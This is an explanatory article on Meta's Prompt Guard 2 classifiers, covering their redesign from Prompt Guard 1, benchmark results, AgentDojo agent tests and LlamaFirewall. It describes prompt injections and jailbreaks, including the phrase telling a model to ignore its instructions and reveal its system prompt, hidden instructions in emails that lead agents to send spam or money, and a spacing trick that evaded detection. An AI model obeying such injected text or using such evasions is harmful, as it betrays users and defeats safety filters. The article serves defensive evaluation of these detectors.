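# Meta's Prompt Guard 2: how the prompt-attack classifiers were redesigned and how well they work

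## The first Prompt Guard and its weaknesses

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small text classifiers that flag attempts to manipulate a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots and agents. Meta released them on 29 April 2025. The 86M model has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) in its backbone, the part that processes the text, and the 22M model has 22 million. Both are open-weight, so developers can download and run them on their own machines. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced them alongside LlamaFirewall, a tool that coordinates several safeguards around an AI system, and Llama Guard 4, a safety filter for text and images.

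The two Prompt Guard 2 models replaced Prompt Guard 1, which Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) introduced on 23 July 2024 together with the Llama 3.1 models. Meta released Prompt Guard 1 for download as Prompt-Guard-86M. Many of Meta's 2025 changes address faults in this first version.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

An application built on an LLM usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and perhaps a document or web page into one input for the model. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) explains that this joining creates the vulnerability. If the document contains commands, the model may follow them as though they came from the developer.

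A jailbreak is a prompt meant to override a model's safety rules or instructions. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in text that a model reads, intended to make the model do something its developer or user did not intend. The injection is direct when the user types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives through third-party content such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Jacob and colleagues describe an attack on the user, in which an email assistant opens an attacker's message and then sends spam without the user's approval.

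Jailbreaks and injections overlap, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page will often phrase them as a jailbreak. But some injections are not jailbreaks. An injected request to recommend one brand of toaster breaks no safety rule, yet it still subverts the application. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, describes Prompt Guard 1 as a filter for both direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections.

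### How a classifier screens text

The classifier runs before the LLM does. The application passes it a text, which it splits into tokens (words or fragments of words), and it returns one raw number for each label it knows. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z* stands for the raw output of a label, the probability of label *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

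The score is the probability of an attack label. The developer picks a threshold, and any score above it counts as an alarm, so the application can block the text. All other text goes to the LLM unaltered. The LLM needs no retraining, so a developer can put such a filter in front of any model.

Two measures of how well the filter works are recall (also called the true-positive rate), which is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose four attacks score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless inputs score 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four attacks and one of the five harmless inputs, so its recall is 75% and its FPR is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would lower the FPR to zero, but it would also lower the recall to 50%.

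The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so it does not depend on the threshold. In the example, the attack scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.90. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Because attacks are rare in real traffic, even a low false positive rate (FPR) can produce more false alarms than real detections. If an application receives 10,000 inputs a day and ten of them are attacks, a detector with a 1% FPR raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most ten correct ones. Jacob and colleagues therefore judge detectors by their recall at FPRs of 1% and below, where a high AUC does not guarantee high recall.

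### What Prompt Guard 1 did

Meta built Prompt Guard 1 on mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual Microsoft model suited to classifying text. It has 86 million backbone parameters and another 192 million for its vocabulary. It is still small enough to run without a graphics processor, so an application can call it before every request to an LLM. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer documents into segments and check each one.

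Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), defines three labels. "Jailbreak" covers text that explicitly tries to override the system prompt or the model's training. "Injection" covers text that appears to contain out-of-place commands, or instructions directed at an LLM. Meta's example is a polite aside asking the model to recommend a certain product over all others. Any other text is "benign".

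Meta advised developers to act only on the jailbreak label when checking users' own messages. People give chatbots instructions all the time, so a filter that flagged all instructions would interfere with ordinary use. For third-party text, such as web pages and tool output, Meta recommended acting on both attack labels. It reasoned that this text should contain nothing resembling a prompt, and that an injection there can harm the user.

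The helper code in Prompt Guard 1's *Model Card* implements this advice with two scores. The score for a user's message is the probability of the jailbreak label. The score for third-party text is the sum of the injection and jailbreak probabilities, which equals 1 minus the probability of "benign". In Meta's examples, a request for a poem gets a jailbreak score of about 0.00001, while a tool output that directs the user to an outside website to reset a password gets a third-party score of 0.97.

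Meta tested the model on five sets of data:

| Test set | Recall | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, same sources as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Injections, same sources as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
| Out-of-distribution jailbreaks, English | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| The same jailbreaks, machine-translated | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Indirect injections from CyberSecEval, Meta's security benchmark | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

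The near-perfect results in the first two rows come from inputs similar to the classifier's training data. The other rows use out-of-distribution data, which differs from the training data, so they are a better guide to what a developer could expect. On out-of-distribution English jailbreaks, the model detected 97.5% of attacks but also flagged 39 of every 1,000 harmless inputs. On indirect injections, where Meta counted either attack label as a detection, it missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

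Meta suggested using the first Prompt Guard unmodified only where some false alarms were tolerable. It recommended fine-tuning the model, meaning further training on examples from the developer's own application. Meta wrote that developers who found a false-positive rate of 3–5% too high could fine-tune the model or raise the threshold.

### False alarms

Raising the threshold reduced false positives but also made Prompt Guard 1 miss more attacks. Jacob and colleagues tested it on about 24,000 inputs, a mixture of chat requests, application prompts and indirect injections built from published attack templates. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks at an FPR of 2.9%. To get the FPR down to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and recall fell to 12.8%. Roughly one harmless input in a hundred therefore scored higher than most of the attacks. Although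 Prompt Guard 1 had the highest AUC of the five existing detectors in the comparison, at 0.874, two of the others caught more attacks at 1% FPR.

The recall figures are somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard 1. Jacob and colleagues counted only the jailbreak label as an alarm, although Meta recommended also using the injection label to detect injections in third-party text. The researchers ignored the injection label because the model had applied it to "hello!" in manual tests, and because the model's developers told them that the jailbreak label was closer to what they were trying to detect. But Meta later measured a similarly low recall of 21.2% at 1% FPR on a private set of jailbreaks, according to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*.

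A greeting contains no instructions, so that alarm was an error. Many other alarms followed from how the injection label was defined. Meta's helper code describes the third-party score as the probability that a text contains embedded instructions, "malicious or benign". Recipes, software manuals and router reset guides are full of instructions, so a classifier that applies this definition correctly may well flag them. Meta eventually dropped the label as "too broad to be useful".

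Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured the extent of this problem with a test set called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". A language model and three human evaluators then removed unsuitable candidates, leaving 113 trigger words. Li and Liu had a language model write harmless sentences using these words and checked the results by hand. The set has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words. A programmer, for example, might use such a word harmlessly when asking whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

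Prompt Guard 1 classified only three of the 339 sentences correctly (0.88%), and each of those three contained a single trigger word. Trigger words don't explain all of its errors, because it also averaged only 26.8% correct on two collections of ordinary harmless text. It recognised 97.1% of attacks, but any filter that flags nearly everything will catch most attacks.

Li and Liu, who were presenting a competing detector, do not state how they reduced the three labels to a single verdict. In one of their illustrations, Prompt Guard 1 marks a harmless sentence as an injection, so they probably counted either attack label as an alarm. If so, they tested user-style sentences with the strict filter that Meta had reserved for third-party text, and a developer who followed Meta's advice would have seen far fewer false alarms. Jacob and colleagues measured a 2.9% FPR with the jailbreak label alone,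 which supports this reading. They used different data, but so large a gap is hard to explain without the injection label.

That defence does not help with third-party text, where Meta wanted the strict filter. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, October 2026) tested Prompt Guard 1 on documents for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to the LLM. Rai had one language model write pairs of questions and documents, some with attacks hidden in the document, and had a second, larger model label them independently. The main test used the 659 pairs on which the two models agreed. Prompt Guard 1 takes a single text, so it was given each document without the question. Its recall was 0.900 and its FPR was 0.690, so it flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless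 documents, many of which were ordinary documentation and how-to text.

Another test used 120 matched pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair contained the same imperative sentence, which was legitimate in one (for example, a command in a software manual) and an attack in the other. Prompt Guard 1 classified both documents correctly in 9.2% of the pairs.

Rai attributes the false alarms to Prompt Guard 1 not being given the question, without which an ordinary instruction looks just like an injected one. This can only be part of the explanation, because a public classifier from the security company Protect AI was also given only the documents, yet it caught 88.8% of the attacks at an FPR of 7.0% and got both documents right in 54.2% of the matched pairs. Prompt Guard 1's definition of an attack therefore looks like the larger cause. The test has limits, since all the documents are synthetic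 and Rai, the sole author, was introducing a rival detector trained on data from the same generator. That overlap favours Rai's detector, but it gives Protect AI's no obvious advantage over Meta's.

The choice of harmless documents also helps explain why Rai's 69% FPR is so much higher than the 1.0% in Meta's card. Meta used documents similar to the attacked ones but with no embedded injections. Many of Rai's contained instructions for a human reader, and a label for embedded instructions is most likely to be wrong on such texts. A developer whose application retrieves manuals or support pages can expect an FPR closer to Rai's.

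### Missed attacks

Prompt Guard 1 was also easy to evade. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reported in July 2024, about a week after the release, that altered spacing cut the model's detection rate on 450 malicious prompts from 100% to 0.2%. The security company Robust Intelligence found the weakness and told Meta, which reportedly acknowledged it and began working on a fix.

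The first version was still available in September 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* repository showed about 4.5 million downloads. In its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, however, Meta tells developers to migrate to the new models.

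## How Prompt Guard 2 was redesigned

Prompt Guard 2 fits into an application the same way the first version did. Meta changed what counts as an attack, how it trained the classifiers and how they split text into tokens. It also added a smaller model.

### A narrower definition of an attack

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for both sizes, defines two labels where Prompt Guard 1 had three. A text is "malicious" if it explicitly attempts to override an LLM's earlier instructions, whether from the developer or the user, and "benign" otherwise. The label depends only on the intent to override, so a message telling a chatbot to forget its instructions and write a haiku is malicious, even though a haiku is harmless and the chatbot might well refuse.

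Meta dropped the injection label because it found that detecting any text that might cause "unintentional instruction-following" was too broad a goal in practice. Meta doesn't elaborate, but its model card for the first version notes that the same prompt can be benign in one application and malicious in another, which may explain why. The classifier receives only the text, so it often cannot distinguish the two cases. An explicit override is easier to recognise from the text alone, because few harmless documents contain a command to disregard all earlier instructions.

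Meta also had reason to think that catching explicit attacks was useful on its own. In the same card, it wrote that less motivated attackers usually use common techniques, which are easy to detect. Elaborate prompts that defeat an LLM's safety training also tend to be easier for a small classifier to spot. When the classifier and the LLM are used together, an attacker needs a text that gets past both.

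The table applies the old and new definitions to four texts. The labels follow from Meta's wording and are not outputs of the models.

| Text | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt | Jailbreak | Malicious |
| A web page contains a hidden request to recommend one product over all others | Injection | Benign |
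| A user plainly asks for help with stealing a car | Benign or injection | Benign |
| A guide explains how to reset a router | Benign or injection | Benign |

The request about the car is an instruction to an LLM, so the old injection label might have applied to it. That made little difference in practice, since Meta advised developers to ignore this label when checking users' messages. Neither version is meant to block requests just because they are harmful. The LLM's own safety training and content filters such as Llama Guard are meant to do that.

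The router guide was ambiguous because the first model card's definition of the injection label excluded it, but the broader description in the helper code included it. Under the new definition, it is clearly benign.

The drawback of this change is that Prompt Guard 2 will probably miss injections like the hidden product plug, which don't explicitly try to override any instructions.

Some of Meta's descriptions of Prompt Guard 2 are too broad, since they fit only the injections that contain an explicit override. The model card presents both models as detectors of prompt injections and jailbreaks, and Meta's developer documentation describes them as a "drop-in replacement" for the first version in all use cases. The *PromptGuard 2* page in Meta's LlamaFirewall documentation is more exact. It gives the target as "universal jailbreak attempts", which may arrive in a user's message or in a tool's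 output. "Universal" presumably refers to wording that an attacker can reuse against many applications.

Meta assigned the remaining injections to another tool, Agent Alignment Checks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes it as an experimental component that inspects an AI agent's written reasoning for signs of prompt injection or of a departure from its goal. In principle, it can catch the product plug by its effect on the agent, whatever the wording. A developer who replaces Prompt Guard 1's strict filter for web pages with Prompt Guard 2 alone therefore loses some coverage but gets fewer false alarms.

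### Training data

Meta built the training set mainly from open-source datasets. The harmless examples include web text, user prompts and instructions for LLMs, and the attacks come from collections of prompt injections and jailbreaks. Including ordinary instructions among the harmless examples teaches the classifier that a command is not in itself an attack.

Meta added synthetic injections of its own and data from red-teaming earlier versions of Prompt Guard. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, so this data can include attacks that an earlier version missed.

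Meta had described the training data of Prompt Guard 1 in almost the same words. It says it expanded the datasets for the second version, but it does not publish their names, sizes or proportions. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much the extra data contributed. They also cannot rule out that a public test set overlaps with the training data, which would make the classifiers look better than they are.

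The new definition must also have affected the training labels. Prompt Guard 1 presumably learned the injection label partly from texts like the product plug, which contain no attempt to override anything. Meta does not explain whether it relabelled these examples as benign, removed them or counted them as malicious. Relabelling them would have trained the new classifiers to let such texts through, while removing them would make the classifiers' response harder to predict.

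### The loss function

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 0.99, the loss is 0.01.

Cross-entropy loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training keeps pushing the classifier's raw outputs further apart, even on examples it already classifies correctly. This can encourage overfitting, in which a classifier learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new text. An overfitted Prompt Guard might classify the harmless prompts in its training set as harmless with near certainty, yet still flag unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts as attacks.

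To counter this, Meta added a penalty to the cross-entropy. It applies when a benign prompt has a large negative energy, a quantity that Meta took from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its simplest form, the energy of an input *x* is

*E*(*x*) = −log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)),

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the classifier's raw output for label *i*. When one raw output is much larger than the others, the energy is close to the negative of that output. A large positive raw output therefore gives a large negative energy.

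Liu and colleagues wanted to recognise images unlike those a classifier had trained on. Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to this. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on small photographs gave a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to an image from an unrelated dataset. The two images' energies differed much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy also worked better across six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax probability wrongly accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 33.0% for energy.

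The researchers then trained the classifier to widen the difference, by adding this term to the cross-entropy:

*L* = mean over familiar inputs of max(0, *E*(*x*) − *m*_in)² + mean over unfamiliar inputs of max(0, *m*_out − *E*(*x*))².

The first part penalises familiar images whose energy is above the cut-off *m*_in, which pushes their energy down. The second penalises unfamiliar images whose energy is below *m*_out, which pushes their energy up. For the photographs, the best cut-offs were −23 for *m*_in and −5 for *m*_out. After this training, the classifier wrongly accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar images, and its accuracy on familiar ones stayed about the same.

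Meta calls its loss a modified version of this one, and the modification is substantial. Liu and colleagues separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones and pushed down the energy of all familiar inputs. Meta wants to separate attacks from harmless prompts, and it discourages very low energy on the harmless prompts in its training set, much as Liu and colleagues did for unfamiliar images. Meta describes no penalty on the energy of malicious prompts, so the classifier can still produce very large raw outputs for attacks.

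The two methods also differ after training. Liu and colleagues used the energy as the score for each new input. In Meta's published examples, Prompt Guard 2 still outputs a label or a probability, and uses energy only in training.

Two hypothetical benign prompts show how the penalty works. The classifier's raw outputs for "benign" and "malicious" are 8 and −4 on the first, and 2 and −2 on the second. Meta doesn't publish the penalty's formula or constants, so the example uses the squared form from Liu and colleagues and an illustrative cut-off of −3.

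| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs (benign, malicious) | 8, −4 | 2, −2 |
| Probability of "benign" | 99.9994% | 98.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.000006 | 0.018 |
| Energy | −8.00 | −2.02 |
| Penalty below −3 | 25 | 0 |

The classifier gets both prompts right. Under cross-entropy alone, the first prompt's more extreme outputs have a slightly lower loss. The penalty gives them a much higher one. Even with the penalty multiplied by 0.1, the weight that Liu and colleagues used, the total loss would be 2.5 for the first prompt and 0.018 for the second. Training would therefore move the classifier away from extreme outputs on benign prompts.

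The penalty does not guarantee better scores. A classifier could in theory avoid it on every benign prompt without changing any score, because energy depends on how high the raw outputs are, while the probabilities depend only on the gap between them. For example, subtracting 6 from both outputs of the first prompt gives 2 and −10. This raises the energy to about −2 and removes the penalty, but the probability of "benign" is still 99.9994%.

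Training probably won't follow exactly that route. The penalty changes each raw output in proportion to the probability of its label, so on the first prompt it acts almost entirely on the "benign" output, which narrows the gap. But the cross-entropy acts to widen the gap, and every adjustment to the parameters also affects the outputs for many other texts. Whether the penalty helps on unfamiliar prompts therefore can't be determined from the mathematics.

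Meta credits the new loss with a dramatic increase in recall at a 1% false positive rate. But it changed the labels, the data and the loss together, and it published no results for a version trained without the penalty.

### Tokenization

Attackers could hide attacks from Prompt Guard 1 just by altering the spacing, because of how such classifiers read text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token.

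A common word is often a single token, but putting spaces inside it makes the tokenizer split it into several shorter tokens with different embeddings. People and capable LLMs can still read the word, but a small classifier that has learned to associate attacks with the usual tokens may miss the attack.

One remedy is to repair the text before it reaches the classifier. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* documents a hotfix that does this in software for running Prompt Guard 1. The hotfix removes "spaces that break apart larger tokens" and is on by default. It protects only applications that use this software, not those that load Prompt Guard 1 directly.

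For Prompt Guard 2, Meta modified the tokenizer to resist attacks that insert whitespace or fragment tokens. Developers who use the supplied tokenizer should get this protection without writing extra code. Meta does not explain how the modified tokenizer works, and attackers can also disguise text in other ways.

Meta also warns that attackers may develop prompts to bypass the new classifiers. It gave a similar warning about Prompt Guard 1 and linked the risk to the model's open release, which lets an attacker test prompts on a private copy until one gets through.

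### Two base models

Meta built both classifiers from Microsoft models that had already gone through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. The 86M model started from mDeBERTa-base and the 22M model from DeBERTa-xsmall.

*DeBERTaV3* (2021), the paper that presents these models, describes a training method in which one network replaces some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives and a second network learns to detect the replacements. The second network then serves as the base for other tasks. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled examples. In Prompt Guard 2, this layer produces the raw outputs for "benign" and "malicious".

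| | 86M model | 22M model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | mDeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-xsmall |
| Layers | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers per token (width) | 768 | 384 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 250,000 | 128,000 |
| Backbone parameters | 86 million | 22 million |
| All parameters | 279 million | 71 million |

Most of the parameters outside the backbone are in the embeddings. Multiplying the vocabulary size by the width gives 192 million embedding parameters for the larger model and about 49 million for the smaller. The larger model's total of 279 million comes from Meta's repository for Prompt Guard 1, which has the same base model and only a few more parameters, needed for a third label.

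Embeddings take up memory but need little computation, because the classifier only looks up the entries for the tokens in its input. The backbone processes every token through all 12 layers, so its size is the better guide to speed. The total parameter count matters more for storage. At four bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up about 1.1 gigabytes and the smaller about 0.28 gigabytes.

The two backbones have the same number of layers, but the smaller one is half as wide. It has about a quarter of the parameters per layer, since that number grows roughly with the square of the width. The loss in general language ability is modest. On a test of whether one English sentence follows from another, *DeBERTaV3* reports 88.1% accuracy for the xsmall model and 90.6% for the English base model, which has an 86-million-parameter backbone. The xsmall model did about as well as a "small" model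 with twice as many backbone parameters but only six layers, and the paper suggests that the xsmall model's extra depth may be the reason.

The 22M model has a clearer disadvantage in languages other than English. Microsoft pretrained mDeBERTa on CC100, a collection of text in many languages, which lets it apply what it learns in one language to others. In one experiment, researchers trained mDeBERTa only on English sentence pairs and tested it in 15 languages. It scored 88.2% in English, 82.6% in French and 75.9% in Hindi. Guessing would score about 33% in any of them.

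Prompt Guard 1 had also detected attacks in non-English languages significantly better when built on mDeBERTa than on ordinary DeBERTa. But no multilingual version of DeBERTa-xsmall was available, so Meta would have had to pretrain one to give the 22M model a multilingual base. In its developer documentation, Meta suggests the 22M model for English-only applications with limited computing resources.

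## Accuracy and speed as measured by Meta

Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on a collection of jailbreaks and in a simulation of AI agents under attack. Both tests included Prompt Guard 1, so they also measure how much the redesign improved the classifiers.

### The jailbreak benchmark

Meta built a private benchmark from datasets that it had not used for training. It wanted to know how the classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar harmless prompts. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* gives these results:

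| | Prompt Guard 1 | 86M model | 22M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Recall at 1% FPR, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AUC, multilingual | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Latency | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

Latency is the time needed to classify one text, in this case 512 tokens on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres.

Between Prompt Guard 1 and the 86M model, the English AUC rose by only 0.011, while recall at 1% FPR more than quadrupled. Both can be true because the AUC is the area under the curve of recall against FPR across all thresholds, and FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the plot's width. A classifier that caught no attacks in that range and every attack above it would still have an AUC of 0.99.

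Prompt Guard 1 had a milder form of this problem. One harmless prompt in a hundred scored higher than almost four-fifths of the attacks. A slightly lower threshold would have caught far more of them, because an AUC of 0.987 requires recall of at least 86% at an FPR of 5%. This may explain why Meta wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that the first classifier "generalizes well to new distributions". Its high recall on unfamiliar English jailbreaks in 2024 was measured at an FPR of 3.9% rather than 1%.

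The difference matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, and the developer sets each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Prompt Guard 1 | 86M model | 22M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| Attacks caught (rounded) | 21 | 98 | 89 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 2.1% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

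For every attack caught, the developer would get about 47 false alarms with Prompt Guard 1 and about ten with the 86M model. That is a large improvement, but an application that blocked every flagged prompt would still turn away those ten harmless prompts. A busy service might want an FPR of 0.1% or less, and the card doesn't report recall in that range.

Meta describes the 22M model's loss of performance as "minimal", which is truer of the AUC than of the recall. At 1% FPR, the 22M model misses 11.3% of attacks, more than four times the 86M model's 2.5%.

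A developer also needs to know which threshold produces a 1% FPR, but the card does not give it. Its sample code picks the label with the larger raw output, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, and the published figures don't include the FPR at that setting. Even if Meta published the threshold, it would produce a different FPR on another application's prompts, so developers would have to set their own using a sample of harmless traffic.

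Meta has not released the benchmark or described its size and sources, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, though other developers also cannot train on it. The benchmark may also be fairly easy, since Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.987 on it, compared with 0.874 in the test by Jacob and colleagues. The improvement over Prompt Guard 1 is probably real, because all three models were tested on the same prompts, but recall may be lower than 97.5% on harder data.

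### Other languages

Meta tested the classifiers in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. On the multilingual data, the 86M model gave a random harmless prompt a higher attack score than a random attack 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for Prompt Guard 1 and 5.8% for the 22M model. The 22M model did worse than Prompt Guard 1 probably because it lacked multilingual pretraining. Meta's description of Prompt Guard 2 as a drop-in replacement for all use cases does not hold for the 22M model outside English.

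The card doesn't report multilingual recall at 1% FPR, and the AUC of 0.942 barely narrows it down, since that AUC is mathematically compatible with any recall from zero to about 95%.

### Speed

The 86M model takes 92.4 milliseconds per classification, the same as Prompt Guard 1. This is expected, since both classifiers have the same base model.

The 22M model takes 19.3 milliseconds, 79% less than the larger model. Meta claims a slightly smaller reduction in latency and compute, of 75% in the model card and "up to 75%" in its announcement. Meta may have based this figure on the backbone, which is 74% smaller in the 22M model. That makes 75% a plausible estimate for compute, but the card doesn't include a separate measurement of compute or any timings on ordinary processors, which many developers might want to use for such a small model.

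Because of the 512-token limit, a developer has to split a web page of 5,000 tokens into ten segments. At the speeds Meta measured, checking them one after another would take about 0.9 seconds with the 86M model and 0.2 seconds with the 22M model. Meta recommends checking the segments in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

Splitting a text also gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a harmless page of ten segments would trigger at least one alarm 9.6% of the time. Segments of the same page tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but developers who screen long documents should still measure the FPR per document.

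### Attacks on simulated agents

Meta's second test used AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment in which an AI agent uses tools to work with invented emails, calendars, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. The agent has 97 tasks to do for its user, such as paying a bill or inviting someone to Slack after finding their address on a website. Each of the 629 test cases combines one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's instructions are in text that the agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

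Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use an LLM to judge this, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. Their two main measures are utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, and the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

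A filter can lower both the attack success rate and utility. In one experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, a classifier from Protect AI checked every tool output and stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection. The attack success rate fell to 8%, but false alarms significantly reduced utility. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a prompt-injection detector cut utility on a revised version of AgentDojo from 82.0% to 41.1% when there were no attacks.

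Meta therefore compared classifiers at the same cost, a 3% reduction in utility. Its measure, the attack prevention rate (APR), is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a classifier stops:

APR = 1 − (attack success rate with the classifier) / (attack success rate without it).

The card does not state this formula explicitly, but it fits the figures in *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of Meta's LlamaFirewall paper. Attacks on agents built with ten different LLMs succeeded 17.6% of the time without a defence and 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2. From these rates, the formula gives an APR of about 81%, consistent with the card's figure for the 86M model. The last column of the table applies the formula to the other classifiers.

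| Classifier | APR at a 3% loss of utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 86M model | 81.2% | 3.3% |
| 22M model | 78.4% | 3.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% | 5.7% |
| ProtectAI | 22.2% | 13.7% |
| Deepset | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% | 15.3% |

On AgentDojo, the 22M model comes much closer to the 86M model than it does on the jailbreak benchmark, and Prompt Guard 1 does far better than its 21.2% recall would suggest. This may be partly because each of AgentDojo's standard attacks repeats the same wording around different goals, which makes the attacks easier to separate from a small set of harmless documents. The limits on false alarms also differ, with a 3% loss of utility on AgentDojo and a 1% FPR on the jailbreak benchmark.

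The wording of the attacks matters especially for Prompt Guard 2 because the classifier looks for explicit attempts to override instructions. The most effective single wording that Debenedetti and colleagues tried tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, which comes close to an explicit override. Another presents the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. The card does not specify which wording Meta used. If Meta used a more explicit one, the APR of 81.2% would overstate the protection against subtler injections.

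Debenedetti and colleagues also warned that a defence can easily stop any one known attack and still be weak. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks adapted to each defence, but Meta's card reports no tests of its classifiers against such attacks.

Meta chose both the competitors and the utility loss at which to compare them. Its table leaves out InjecGuard, Li and Liu's 2024 detector. The 3% limit on lost utility is reasonable for a filter that must not disrupt normal work, but it puts classifiers that raise many false alarms at a disadvantage. Protect AI's detector did much better in the original AgentDojo experiments, which allowed a larger loss of utility. A developer who would accept a larger loss to stop more attacks cannot tell from Meta's table which classifier would be best.

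Newer LLMs can also be harder to attack than those of 2025. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A classifier with the same APR would prevent fewer attacks on such a model.

### Prompt Guard 2 in LlamaFirewall

Meta does not expect Prompt Guard 2 to protect agents by itself. In LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in its own products and services, the classifier is meant to catch known attack patterns quickly, according to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*. Agent Alignment Checks (AlignmentCheck) handles subtler attacks.

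AlignmentCheck is an LLM, usually a large one such as Llama 4 Maverick. It compares the agent's reasoning and planned actions with the user's original request. If a user asked for a flight and the agent starts planning to forward emails, AlignmentCheck can stop it. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as the first open-source safeguard to audit an LLM's reasoning in real time to defend against injections. On a private dataset, it caught 83% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.5%.

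This approach needs far more computing power than a small classifier. In the software that Chennabasappa and colleagues released, Prompt Guard 2 runs from a local copy, while AlignmentCheck requires an access key for Together, a company that hosts large models. AlignmentCheck therefore sends the agent's reasoning off the developer's machines, which may be a problem for applications that handle confidential data.

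Meta also tested the two safeguards together on AgentDojo. Gentyala (2025), in *Securing Application-to-Application Traffic with AI/AGI/ML-Powered Virtual Firewalls*, lists the results for each combination:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Gentyala's article mislabels the 22M model's English recall of 88.7% as a multilingual result, but the attack success rates it gives for no defence and for both safeguards together match the rounded figures in *Cybersecurity for Agents*.

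The 7.53% for Prompt Guard 2 alone is more than twice the 3.3% from the comparison of classifiers, probably because the threshold was higher. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. That would fit the smaller loss of utility, which was 0.72 percentage points here, or 1.5% of its starting value, whereas the comparison allowed a 3% reduction.

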